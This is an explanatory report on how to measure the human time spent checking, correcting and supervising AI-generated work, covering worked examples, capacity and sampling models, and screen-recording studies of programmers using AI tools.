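# Measuring how much human time it takes to verify AI-generated work

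## What counts as time spent verifying AI work

Verification time is the time people spend checking and correcting an AI system's output and supervising the system while it works. It includes the time an accountant spends tracing the figures in an AI-written summary back to the ledger. It also includes the time a programmer spends watching a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands over many steps with little human input) and stopping it when it starts on the wrong file. Employers and economists want to know how long verification takes because a tool that drafts a document in one minute saves little time if someone then needs an hour to check it.

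Verification time is hard to measure partly because people mean different things by "verification". Some researchers count minutes of reading, some count days until a reviewer signs off, and some ask workers whether they check at all. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, uses "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) to mean the time and mental energy that people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. Feigh includes mental strain and lost motivation in the burden, so verification time is only the part that a clock can record. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) distinguishes the burden, which is the labour itself, from the verification bottleneck, which is the point at which an organisation's capacity to check limits what it can produce. A firm with plenty of reviewers could have a heavy burden but no bottleneck.

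### Checking, correcting and supervising

Suppose an analyst at a housing charity wants a report on local rents. From 1:00 to 1:10 she writes instructions for an AI agent. The agent works from 1:10 to 1:40. She watches it for five minutes, stopping it once from using an outdated dataset, and answers email for the other twenty-five. From 1:40 to 2:10 she compares 16 of the draft's 40 factual statements with their sources and finds two errors. She fixes them by 2:25, decides the report is good enough and passes it to her team lead, who opens it at 4:15, reads it for ten minutes and sends it out. At 4:30 a colleague in finance notices that one rent figure looks odd, spends twelve minutes tracing it and another eight correcting it.

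The three people together spent 52 minutes checking, 23 correcting and 5 supervising, for a total of 80 minutes of verification time. The ten minutes spent writing instructions do not count, and neither does the email. Models of AI-assisted work draw similar distinctions. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides human effort into specifying a task, breaking it into pieces, verifying the output and correcting it. Of these, only verifying and correcting count as verification time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) also separates specifying, waiting, checking and repair. The boundary is less clear in practice, since an instruction the analyst types halfway through a run is supervision if it stops a mistake, but specification if she has changed her mind about what she wants.

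Checking and correcting need separate figures because even a perfect draft takes time to check, while correcting time depends on how many errors the checker finds. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the two as separate costs. The cost of checking rises with the share of errors the worker sets out to detect, and the cost of correcting arises only when the AI has made an error and the worker has caught it. A low figure for correcting may therefore mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is checking them.

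Supervising is the hardest part to time because attention comes and goes while the agent runs. It is also an old kind of work. David Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, described a shift from manual control towards monitoring, planning and handling faults. Current studies categorize time differently. Surveys of "botsitting", the minding of AI tools, use their own categories, and some studies of recorded programming sessions label each stretch by the programmer's state.

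### Before acceptance, after it, and at someone else's desk

Verification can happen before anyone accepts the output, after acceptance, or later, when a colleague receives the work and has to use it. In the rent report, 50 of the 80 minutes came before the analyst accepted the draft, the team lead spent 10 afterwards, and finance spent 20. A study that stopped timing when the analyst accepted the draft would miss more than a third of the total.

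Lijo gives a clearer example. Two analysts ask the same model for the same one-page brief, which takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6. Measured by time alone, the careless analyst saved 28 minutes more, but the two wrong figures are still in the brief, and whoever finds them will have to spend time correcting them. Lijo calls this "moved time".

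Organisations also postpone or remove human checking on purpose. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that lets some low-risk code changes go into use before a human reviews them and removes human review for others, including some that AI agents wrote. Elsewhere, no one decides to drop the checking, but it still does not happen. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, found that 66 percent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. They mention the consulting firm Deloitte Australia, which apologised after AI-generated errors turned up in an A$440,000 report it had prepared for the federal government.

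Where the checking happens also affects how many times it has to be done. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that the author of a scientific text structures an argument once, while every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If a tutor needs an hour to check a set of AI-written study notes, and each of 200 students would otherwise need five minutes, having the tutor check them takes one hour instead of almost seventeen. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of such materials in a university course, favours having a named tutor check them before release. It also asks course teams to log the time and the changes for each item, so that they can notice a decline in checking before it affects students.

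### Attention time and elapsed time

Attention time is the time a person spends actively checking. Elapsed time is the clock time during which an item is open or waiting for review, whether or not anyone is looking at it. The rent report's elapsed time, from finished draft to release, was 165 minutes, and the report was unopened for 110 of them.

Meta's code review team tracked "Time In Review", the hours that a code change waits for a reviewer to act (Meta, 2022). In early 2021 the median was a few hours, but the slowest quarter of changes waited up to a day longer. The team wanted to shorten the wait but feared that reviewers under pressure would approve changes without reading them, so it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change. If Time In Review falls while Eyeball Time holds steady, reviewers are starting sooner, but if both fall, they may be rubber-stamping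 changes.

Many software studies report only elapsed time. The RADAR evaluation reports "diff review wall time", which includes both waiting for review and the review itself, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. Elapsed time also can't be converted to attention at a fixed rate. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) separates the two in a queueing model. Human attention is review time plus any later rework, while the wait also depends on how busy the team is and how unpredictable the jobs are. In the model, average attention per task can fall while the average wait grows, because a few AI errors go undetected at first and later need long repairs.

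*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) measures effort by counting the comments and reviews on a pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project, submitted for review before it becomes part of the code. The study doesn't use time to approval as a measure because it seems to be a different construct from effort. The size of a pull request correlated only weakly with delay in earlier work, and more strongly with the comment and review count. That reasoning seems right, although a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing to say adds little to the count.

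### Why checking has no natural end

A writer usually knows when a text is finished or good enough, but Feigh argues that a checker has no such signal. The checker has to decide what to check and how, without knowing whether an error exists, where it might be or what form it would take. Finding an error starts a new round of correcting and rechecking. When a tool is usually right, a long check may find nothing, which makes the effort feel wasted and the checker less vigilant.

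Something other than completion therefore has to stop the clock, perhaps a deadline or a habit. This is why the time people spend cannot show how much time the work needed. Required checking time is the time needed to find errors at a stated rate, and it has no value until somebody states the rate. Lijo uses a formula from search theory for a person who looks steadily with no clue where the error is. The chance of having found an error after V minutes is

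1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Solved for V, this gives a required time of κ · ln(1/(1 − s)) for a detection chance of s. With κ at 5 minutes, an illustrative value, a 90 percent chance takes about 11.5 minutes and a 99 percent chance about 23. Six minutes of checking gives 70 percent.

The curve is optimistic in that it approaches certainty as review time increases. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for errors that survive any amount of review, in which case a sufficiently strict standard can't be met however long the review takes. For the analyst, one such error would be a rent figure copied correctly from a source that is wrong.

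Her own shortfall is easier to work out. She checked 16 statements in 30 minutes, a little under two minutes each. If she picks statements at random and comparing them with the source always exposes an error, she would have to check 36 of the 40 to find 90 percent of the wrong ones on average. That would take about 68 minutes, 38 more than she spent. She found two errors in the 16 statements, which suggests there were about three more among the 24 she skipped, and finance came across one of them.

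Handing the whole question to the machine would have left her with a problem that Woods described in 1985. Woods was writing about expert systems, programs that collected data from a user and returned a recommended solution. The user remained responsible for the outcome but in practice could only accept or reject the recommendation. Woods called this the responsibility/authority double-bind. Users either reject every recommendation, finding grounds to distrust the machine if necessary, or in effect give up the decision. Referring a case to a human specialist is different because authority and responsibility generally pass to the specialist together.

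People who use AI now have more options than that, since they can edit a draft or ask for another one. They are still responsible for the result, though, and this can increase the time they spend checking. A practitioner quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) goes through results line by line, explaining, "I'm accountable for it." In the most extreme strategy, which Woods considered plausible, the user solves the problem independently and compares the answers. Verification then takes at least as long as the original task, so the tool saves no time, though it may improve reliability.

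### Totals, units and the checking that human work needs

Total verification time can rise while the time spent on each item falls. The total matters to a manager staffing a review team, and hours per unit of output matter to anyone asking how closely people check the work. The load on each reviewer is a third measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

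Gross verification time is all the time people spend verifying AI output. Net time subtracts the checking that human work would have needed anyway. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* assumes that work needed no verification before AI, which makes gross and net time equal. That assumption is false for code. Meta's rule in 2022, for example, was that every change needed a review. The assumption doesn't hold for most reports either. If the analyst had written her report without AI, she might have reread it for 15 minutes, and the team lead would still have spent 10 minutes checking it. If finance then had no questions, net time would be 55 minutes, compared with a gross time of 80.

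Subtracting minutes also hides a change in what reviewers do. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight review activities by how much time they take, with 1 taking the most. Running the code or trying it out moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written pull requests to 4.91 for AI-written ones, while writing feedback moved down to 6.06. The ranks don't measure minutes, so total review time may have risen or fallen.

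When AI raises the volume of work, calculating net time also requires deciding how many reports' worth of ordinary checking to subtract. Suppose the analyst now produces three reports instead of one, and a report written without AI takes 25 minutes to check. Subtracting 25 minutes shows how her checking workload has changed, because she would have had only one report to check without AI. If the question is whether AI text is harder to check, the right deduction is 75 minutes, the time needed to check three reports written without AI.

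The table collects what the single afternoon yields.

| What someone might report as "verification time" | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The analyst's checking | 30 |
| The analyst's checking, correcting and supervising | 50 |
| Checking by all three people | 52 |
| All attention time, gross | 80 |
| All attention time, net of checking a hand-written report | 55 |
| Elapsed time from finished draft to release | 165 |
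| Required checking time for the analyst to find 90 percent of wrong statements | 68 |

### Coverage and elasticity

Coverage is the share of AI output that a human checks at all. The analyst checked 16 of 40 statements, so her coverage was 40 percent. Measured by documents it was 100 percent, because she opened the only one, so a coverage figure needs a unit. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) count claims, so a reviewer who always checks five covers half of a text with 10 claims and 6.25 percent of a text with 80. Coverage also differs from depth. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a human-written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. An approval without a comment counts only towards the first share, however briefly the reviewer looked.

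Verification elasticity expresses how checking moves with volume. It is the percentage change in verification time that goes with a one percent change in output, and in practice:

elasticity = change in log verification hours ÷ change in log output.

Suppose output doubles and verification time rises by 20 percent. The elasticity is the logarithm of 1.2 divided by the logarithm of 2, or 0.18/0.69, which is about 0.26. If the charity went from one such report in an afternoon to two, verification time would rise from 80 minutes to 96, or 48 minutes per report. Logarithms give the same elasticity whether output rises or falls, while plain percentages give 0.20 for this increase and 0.33 for its reversal. An elasticity of 1 means that verification time grows in proportion to output, and 0 means that it stays the same however much the AI produces.

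Liang estimates a closely related number by regressing the logarithm of human effort on the logarithm of task size. The values fall between 0.999 and 1.004, which means effort grows almost exactly in proportion to task size. However, the tasks were simulated, and Liang acknowledges that the model's assumptions build in this proportionality. The measure also includes the effort of specifying the task. The method is a useful template for analyzing real hours, but the results are not evidence about what real people do.

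An elasticity below 1 has several possible causes. People may be checking a smaller share of the output or reading each item less closely, but they may also have better tools or easier material. Hours and output alone cannot distinguish these causes, so coverage and required time have to be reported with the elasticity. Bańka and Chudziak's figures show how much the time spent can differ from the time required. Under their assumptions, in which an unreliable text contains two false claims, a reviewer who wants to be 80 percent sure of a text that passes has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. If each claim takes equally long to check, required time has an elasticity of 1, but a reviewer who always stops at five claims spends the same time on both texts, so time spent has an elasticity of 0.

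### The instruments

Researchers can use recordings of screens or eye movements to code a work session minute by minute, usually for a small number of people. Telemetry, the time-stamped records that software makes automatically, can cover whole companies for years or a single experiment. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026), for example, uses system logs from an experiment to capture how people verify AI text that contains invented citations. In surveys, workers recall what they did, but their answers may not include minutes. *Alignment Debt* (2025) recorded whether respondents cross-checked AI answers and how many kinds of source they used. In a time diary, workers write down what they did and for how long, either during the day or at the end of it. In experience sampling, workers report what they are doing when prompted at random or scheduled moments, and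 the share of prompts at which they are checking AI work is an estimate of the share of working time they spend on it.

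## Models of limited checking time and growing output

The simplest model of verification covers one person and one task. The person asks an AI system for a draft, reviews it, and does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

time with AI = generation + review + (chance of rejection × time to do the task by hand).

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) puts measured values into this formula. It presents an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work. The cost analysis covers 220 of these tasks. The professionals estimated how long each task takes by hand, and colleagues in the same occupation checked the estimates, which average 404 minutes. Review takes 109 minutes, based on software that timed experts as they graded the work. The chance of rejection is the share of cases in which the grader did not prefer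 the model's work to a human professional's.

GPT-5 won 39 percent of these comparisons and needed about 4.5 minutes per draft. The formula gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. The table also covers the case where the person keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, draft alone | Speed-up, one try and then by hand | Speed-up, trying until a draft passes |
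|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

With these inputs, AI saves time only if the win rate is above about 27 percent, which is review time divided by the time to do the task by hand. Below that, asking for another draft increases the expected total time, because each draft takes another 109 minutes to review. Review time also limits how much faster the work can get. Even with a model that won every comparison and produced drafts instantly, a person would be at most 3.7 times as fast as one working alone. The win rates are from 2024 and 2025 models and are out of date, but this limit depends only on the two human times.

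The 109 minutes is how long graders spent, which may not be how long checking requires, because they were ranking two or more pieces of work against each other and nobody recorded which errors they missed. The formula also adds the full 404 minutes for every rejected draft. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losing work, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar", and a worker could presumably repair much of it in less than 404 minutes.

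The calculation also seems to err in the opposite direction, by understating the time spent redoing work. The models won more often on short tasks, so long tasks account for a disproportionate share of rejections. The averages alone reproduce the published speed-ups for GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which suggests that the calculation ignores this pattern. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the review that human work would have needed and the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's failures.

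### From one task to many

If every task needs 109 minutes of review, ten tasks need 1,090 minutes. Liang's model likewise assumes that effort grows in proportion to the volume of work, and that better AI agents lower only the effort per unit of work.

Suppose a supervisor wants at least an 80 percent chance that an agent working on a long job has made no mistake since the last check. If the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, the supervisor has to check every 22 steps. At 99.9 percent, checking every 223 steps is enough. The more reliable agent needs about a tenth as many checks, but the number of checks still grows in proportion to the length of the job.

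Liang also lists conditions that would break the pattern. If one instruction settles many later decisions, or an agent learns from corrections during the job, the effort of instructing it could grow much more slowly than the job. Automated tests could keep checking time constant regardless of output size. The model describes how much effort a job requires but doesn't account for whether anyone has enough time to do it.

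### When the hours run out

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, starts from a fixed stock of human checking time. Some share m of the checking is work that machines can do at any volume. People have to do the rest, and when they run short of time, the share of output that gets checked is

checked share = m + (1 − m) × human capacity ÷ human load.

Human load is the number of outputs multiplied by the human time each one needs. If m is 0.2 and capacity covers half the load, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, of which people check 0.4. If output doubles and capacity stays the same, capacity covers a quarter of the load and the checked share falls to 0.4, of which people check 0.2. The share that people check has halved, but a company that tracked only the combined figure would see a drop of one third. As output keeps growing, the combined figure approaches m and the share that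 people check approaches zero.

A model of peer review arrives at nearly the same formula. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, define verification pressure as

pressure = number of claims × cost of verifying each ÷ verification capacity.

When pressure is above 1, the share of claims that reviewers verify is 1 divided by the pressure. This is Gan's result with m set to zero. A conference with 1,000 papers that need 10 hours each and 5,000 hours of reviewer time has a pressure of 2, so reviewers can verify half the papers. You et al. also adjust for how decisive the evidence is, which a log of reviewing hours would not show. If the evidence from those 10 hours scores 0.5 for decisiveness, where 1 is the maximum, each paper effectively needs 20 hours, the pressure is 4, and reviewers can verify a quarter of the papers.

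The models differ on what happens to the work that nobody has time to check properly. In the peer-review model, reviewers judge it by cheap signals such as benchmark scores or polish. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r),

where q is the verified share and r is the variance of the errors in those cheap signals, relative to the variance in true value. With q at 0.5 and r at 5, the correlation is 0.67. That may be too generous. The formula treats every score as a blend of checked and unchecked judgment. If reviewers verify half the papers fully and the other half not at all, the square disappears and the correlation is 0.53.

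As checking weakens and q falls, authors gain more from effort on looking good than from effort on being right, and past a certain point they have no reason to put any effort into being right. Pressure would therefore increase the number of errors as well as let more of them through. You et al. have not tested this, but they say it would count against their model if a field kept its scores close to true quality for years despite high pressure and noisy signals.

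Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, by contrast expect software teams to keep approving changes at any volume, because company rules require a person to approve each one. Once reviewers have less time per change than they need to understand it, they approve it because the automated tests passed. Coverage, counted in approvals, stays at 100 percent, and the records look the same as when people were reading the code.

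They describe this as an abrupt switch but offer no data. Reviewers presumably reach their limits at different volumes, so a team's average would decline gradually even if each person switched suddenly. Some evidence about thinner checking comes from patent offices. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less valid on average. Having less time made their checking worse, but they still made a decision on every application.

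### Whether capacity can catch up

Organisations can hire more reviewers, so reviewing hours are fixed only in the short run at best. Naito assumes that the load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount. Load always overtakes capacity eventually, and one-off improvements delay this by surprisingly little. If load grows by 30 percent a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95 percent delays it by 11.4 years.

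This depends heavily on the assumption that capacity grows linearly. Naito shows that if capacity also grows by a percentage each year, load overtakes it only by growing at a higher rate. Some institutions can tie capacity to load. For example, a conference that requires every submitting team to supply a reviewer gets more reviewers whenever it gets more papers, though the reviewers may not be any better.

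Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give an economic reason to expect capacity to lag. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes come to light ÷ expert's experience.

A firm automates a task when a machine costs less than a worker, and it verifies the output when verification costs less than the firm is willing to spend. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and competition pushes firms to automate them anyway. More experienced experts check faster, but hiring them makes verification more expensive if their wages rise faster than their speed. The supply of AI labour grows with investment in computers, but the capacity for oversight grows only as fast as people can learn. Catalini and colleagues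 conclude that firms will have to ration checking and rely on samples.

They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over the junior tasks they used to learn from. Gan models the same process with a delay. The number of senior evaluators doesn't change until the smaller cohorts of juniors reach senior level, and in one illustrative scenario half of the eventual decline then takes about two more decades. No current dataset could show this decline.

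In this theory, the cost to verify includes the years during which someone remains responsible for a decision, such as an investment, so it is not a measure of minutes spent checking. A ten-minute review can therefore have a very high cost to verify, and a firm could stop verifying without saving many hours. Researchers can more easily test the role of liability. In the model, firms spend more on checking when they have to pay for failures themselves, so two firms with the same growth in AI output could have quite different verification elasticities.

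### What a partial check can find

A reviewer who has time to check only a sample of claims may miss every error. Suppose a text has 100 claims, 2 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks 20 at random and always recognises an error. The chance that both errors are among the 80 unchecked claims is 80/100 × 79/99, or 64 percent, so the reviewer has a 36 percent chance of catching at least one. If the text has 200 claims and still only 2 errors, checking 20 gives the reviewer a 19 percent chance.

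In the longer text, the reviewer needs about 40 checks to restore the 36 percent chance of catching at least one error. A 90 percent chance requires 69 checks in the shorter text and 137 in the longer one.

The result depends on how the number of errors changes. If the 200 claims contain 4 errors, 20 checks have a 35 percent chance of catching at least one, nearly the same as before. But the reviewer still finds only 0.4 errors on average, so 3.6 remain, compared with 1.6 in the shorter text.

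A reader usually faces the reverse problem of deciding whether to trust the rest of a text after a sample has turned up no errors. Suppose the text was equally likely beforehand to be clean or to contain two errors. If 20 checked claims all turn out to be correct, the chance that the text is clean is 61 percent if it has 100 claims and 55 percent if it has 200. Bańka and Chudziak simulated such audits with labelled claims from two fact-checking datasets. With five checks per text and two errors in each unreliable text, the share of texts that passed rose from 61 to 94 percent as length grew from 10 to 80 claims, while the chance that a passing text was clean fell from 82 to 53 percent. The approval rate can therefore rise because the checks have become less informative, even if the work has not improved.

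When one claim in five was wrong at every length, the decline was much smaller, from 82 to 76 percent, so sampling works worst on text that is almost entirely correct.

These calculations are too optimistic in one respect, because reviewers overlook some errors in the claims they check. Experienced readers partly offset this by checking suspicious figures first, which the calculations don't account for. That advantage may shrink as AI text becomes uniformly fluent and wrong figures look like all the others.

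### Fewer errors, and machines that check

Naito accepts that better models make fewer mistakes, but argues that rare errors are harder to catch. Naito cites research on human inspection in which people checked less when errors were rare and missed a larger share of them.

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs, 5 percent of which contain an error, and catch 80 percent of the errors. They catch 40 and miss 10. A better model then cuts the error rate to 2 percent, but output grows to 4,000, and the reviewers, who are busier and seldom see a mistake, catch only half of the errors. The log still shows 40 caught errors, but the number missed has risen from 10 to 40.

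The share of outputs with a missed error is 1 percent in both cases, so whether things have got worse depends on whether the number or the rate matters. Naito argues that the number matters wherever a single failure can do severe harm. But rare errors are a growing problem only while volume and inattention together increase faster than the model improves. If the error rate had fallen to 0.25 percent, the 4,000 outputs would have contained only 10 errors, and the reviewers could have stopped checking without missing more than before.

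Required checking time also depends on how an organisation states its standard. If the standard is to find a given share of the errors, as in the rent report, the time needed does not depend on the number of errors. If the standard is instead to leave no more than one wrong claim per hundred on average, a text with two errors per hundred claims needs half its claims checked, and a text with one needs no checking. Models that make fewer errors therefore save checking time only under the second standard, but applying it requires knowing the error rate, which also takes checking to find out.

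Machine checks raise m in Gan's formula, and if m reaches 1, growth in output no longer matters. These checks are most convincing when they have a definite answer, as when a program reruns a calculation. You et al. want AI reviewers to do checks of this kind, such as repeating an experiment with different random seeds and giving people the logs, instead of writing opinions that imitate human reviews.

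Results for less clear-cut work are mixed. In the GDPval study, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also prompted GPT-5 to inspect its own files before submitting them. This eliminated stray black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, but the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86 to 64 percent.

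A checker that resembles the generator may share its mistakes. If 40 of 1,000 AI-written claims are wrong, a checker that catches 90 percent of the errors leaves 4, while one that is prone to the same mistakes as the generator and catches only half leaves 20. Either way, all 1,000 claims count as machine-checked. Catalini and colleagues warn that such checks can make the verified share look stable while real reliability falls. An ordinary software test has the same weakness if the AI system that misread the instructions also wrote the test.

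More machine checks could even reduce human checking. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a reviewer with limited time relies on the evidence that is quickest to read, and so looks at passed tests instead of the code. That is plausible, but the loss has to be weighed against the errors that the tests catch, which their model leaves out. If the tests catch more errors than the reviewer would have found by reading the code, the team is better off even though its members understand less of what they approve.

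### Patterns that would tell the models apart

If output doubles at an organisation whose reviewers are already fully occupied, the models predict different combinations of total review hours, the share of items checked and the time spent on each.

| Model | Total human checking time | Share of output that people check | Minutes per item checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in proportion to output (Liang) | Doubles | Unchanged | Unchanged |
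| Fixed capacity, some items skipped (Gan; You and colleagues) | Unchanged | Halves | Unchanged |
| Approval without understanding (Romanchuk and Bondar) | Unchanged or lower | Unchanged, counted in approvals | Halves or falls further |
| Machine checks replace human ones | Grows slowly or falls | Falls | Depends on what is left for people |

The elasticity can be zero in both the second and third rows. A study needs both coverage and minutes per item to distinguish them, because the third organisation would appear to check everything if the study only counted approvals. The pattern in the first row requires extra hours, so a study should record whether the organisation hired people or existing reviewers worked longer. Some organisations will skip no items and let the queue grow, so elapsed time will rise while attention time per item stays the same.

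Comparing organisations could test the role of liability. If Catalini and colleagues are right, checking time per output should fall less where the firm pays for its own failures than where customers or the public bear the losses.

None of these measurements shows whether reviewers catch fewer errors when their checks are shorter. A researcher could test this by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch before and after output grows. The planted errors should come from real AI drafts, because a machine checker may easily spot invented mistakes but miss the kind it would make itself.

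## Timing people from recordings of their work sessions

To distinguish between the models of limited checking time, researchers need to know how many minutes people spend checking each item. Screen recordings are the most detailed way to measure this. They show the AI's draft arriving, the person scrolling through it and any edits that follow, and researchers can replay them. But someone has to watch each recording and decide what the person was doing, so the studies are small. The studies described here all follow programmers.

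### From video to minutes

The researcher records the screen and preferably also logs when AI output appeared and when the person accepted or rejected it. The researcher then cuts the recording into segments, either at the logged events or wherever the visible activity changes. A labeller gives each segment only one label, such as "writing a prompt" or "reviewing AI output", from a fixed list, so that the minutes add up to the length of the session. The labeller therefore needs a rule for segments in which the person did two things.

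Labellers can disagree, particularly about someone who is sitting still. To find out how often, two of them label the same stretch of video independently. A common summary of the result is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance.

If two labellers disagree about 12 percent of a recording, and random labels in the same proportions would differ on 60 percent of it, alpha is 1 − 0.12/0.60, or 0.80. Alpha can be this high even when the labellers disagree about most of a short activity. If reviewing takes up only 5 percent of the session, for example, that disagreement would lower alpha by less than 0.1.

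The last step is to add up the minutes under each label. Most results are shares of the session, and there are two ways to average them. Suppose one person spends 4 minutes of a 10-minute session checking, and another spends 6 minutes of an hour. The average of their two shares is 25 percent, but checking took only 14 percent of their combined time. The first figure describes a typical person, but an employer needs the second to work out the total cost.

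### Checks that come after acceptance

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers label recordings of their own work. Each programmer spent up to about 20 minutes on a set task with GitHub Copilot. The August 2022 version of Copilot suggested anything from a line to a whole function when the programmer paused. A log recorded when each suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted or rejected it, and these moments divided the recording into segments. Within minutes of finishing, the programmers watched their videos and gave each segment one of twelve labels. They labelled 3,137 segments, which averaged about five seconds each.

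Programmers are better placed than an observer to label their own sessions, because an observer would have to guess whether someone who has stopped typing is checking a suggestion or planning the next function. But nobody could check the programmers' labels, and two programmers may have drawn the line between checking and planning in different places. They marked 353 segments, or 6.5 percent of the session time, as "I don't know", mostly because the video was unclear.

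Verifying suggestions took 22.4 percent of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14 percent. The share spent verifying varied a lot from person to person, and there were only 21 participants, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from roughly 16 to 28 percent. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3 percent, so editing took about 12 percent. Eleven of the participants had never used Copilot before, and experienced users might divide their time differently.

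One of the twelve labels, "deferring thought for later", covers suggestions that a programmer accepted without fully checking, intending to come back to them. Some programmers wanted to see the code in its normal colours before checking it. Others wanted to let Copilot finish, because a suggested line can refer to a function that Copilot has yet to write. The participants used this label 61 times. They later edited 53 percent of the suggestions they deferred, compared with 18 percent of those they checked before accepting.

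If the clock stops at acceptance, it misses the checking that follows. Mozannar and colleagues therefore add the two parts:

verification time for a suggestion = checking before acceptance + checking after acceptance.

Counting the time programmers spent checking suggestions after accepting them raises the mean for deferred suggestions from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds and the median from 1.99 to 6.48. The mean rises more because a few suggestions took very long to check. Of the suggestions that programmers had checked before accepting, 19 percent got a second check, and counting it raises the mean for the whole group from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds.

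Time-to-accept figures from software logs need this correction, but the 22.4 percent figure does not, because the programmers labeled checking the same way before and after acceptance. The omitted time was also modest in 2022. If 12 seconds of checking were left out for each of the 61 deferrals, the total would be about 12 minutes in a little over four hours of work. The correction probably matters more for coding agents, which can change several files before anyone reads the code.

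### Reviewing time in METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used recordings in a larger experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average and chose the tasks themselves. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now well out of date. The developers recorded their screens and noted how many minutes they spent on each task.

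Labellers went through 143 hours of video, 29 percent of all the time the developers worked, and marked the activities to within about 10 seconds. METR checked one in ten of their submissions and paid a bonus for accurate timing. Becker and colleagues then dropped recordings that were missing too much video, showed forbidden AI use, or differed in length by more than 20 percent from the time the developer reported. That left 84 hours in 74 recordings, 44 of them from tasks on which the developer could use AI.

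The label "reading generation" meant reviewing what the AI had suggested. "AI code cleaning" meant changing accepted code, from fixing the spacing to minor restructuring, as long as the developer kept most of it. "Waiting on generation" meant waiting for the AI to respond. On tasks with AI, reviewing and cleaning together took about 9 percent of the time and waiting took about 4 percent. The 74 recordings average 68 minutes, so these shares come to roughly six minutes and three minutes per task.

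Six minutes seems short, given that three quarters of the developers reported reading every line of the AI code they used. The labels partly explain this. Running tests had its own labels, regardless of who wrote the code, so time spent checking AI code by running it counted as testing, not reviewing. Labellers also counted a mixed stretch as writing code if the developer was writing for more than half of it, so a quick look at AI code in the middle of typing could go uncounted. The 9 percent is therefore better read as a lower bound on time spent checking and correcting.

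The choice of recordings probably affects the figure too. Labellers started with the shortest videos, and the average task in the trial took two hours, nearly twice as long as the average recording. Many developers also did not record the small fixes they made after a colleague had reviewed their code. According to their written notes, they spent an average of 15 minutes on such fixes when they had been allowed to use AI and 9 minutes when they had not, although the difference could be due to chance. The trial did not time the colleagues who reviewed the code.

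Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's generations in Cursor. They discarded about 1.3 or more for each one they kept, and any time spent reading those counts toward the time it took to get the one they kept. Sometimes they kept nothing, as when one developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code by hand.

### Believed and measured speed

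Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. After the trial, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38 percent.

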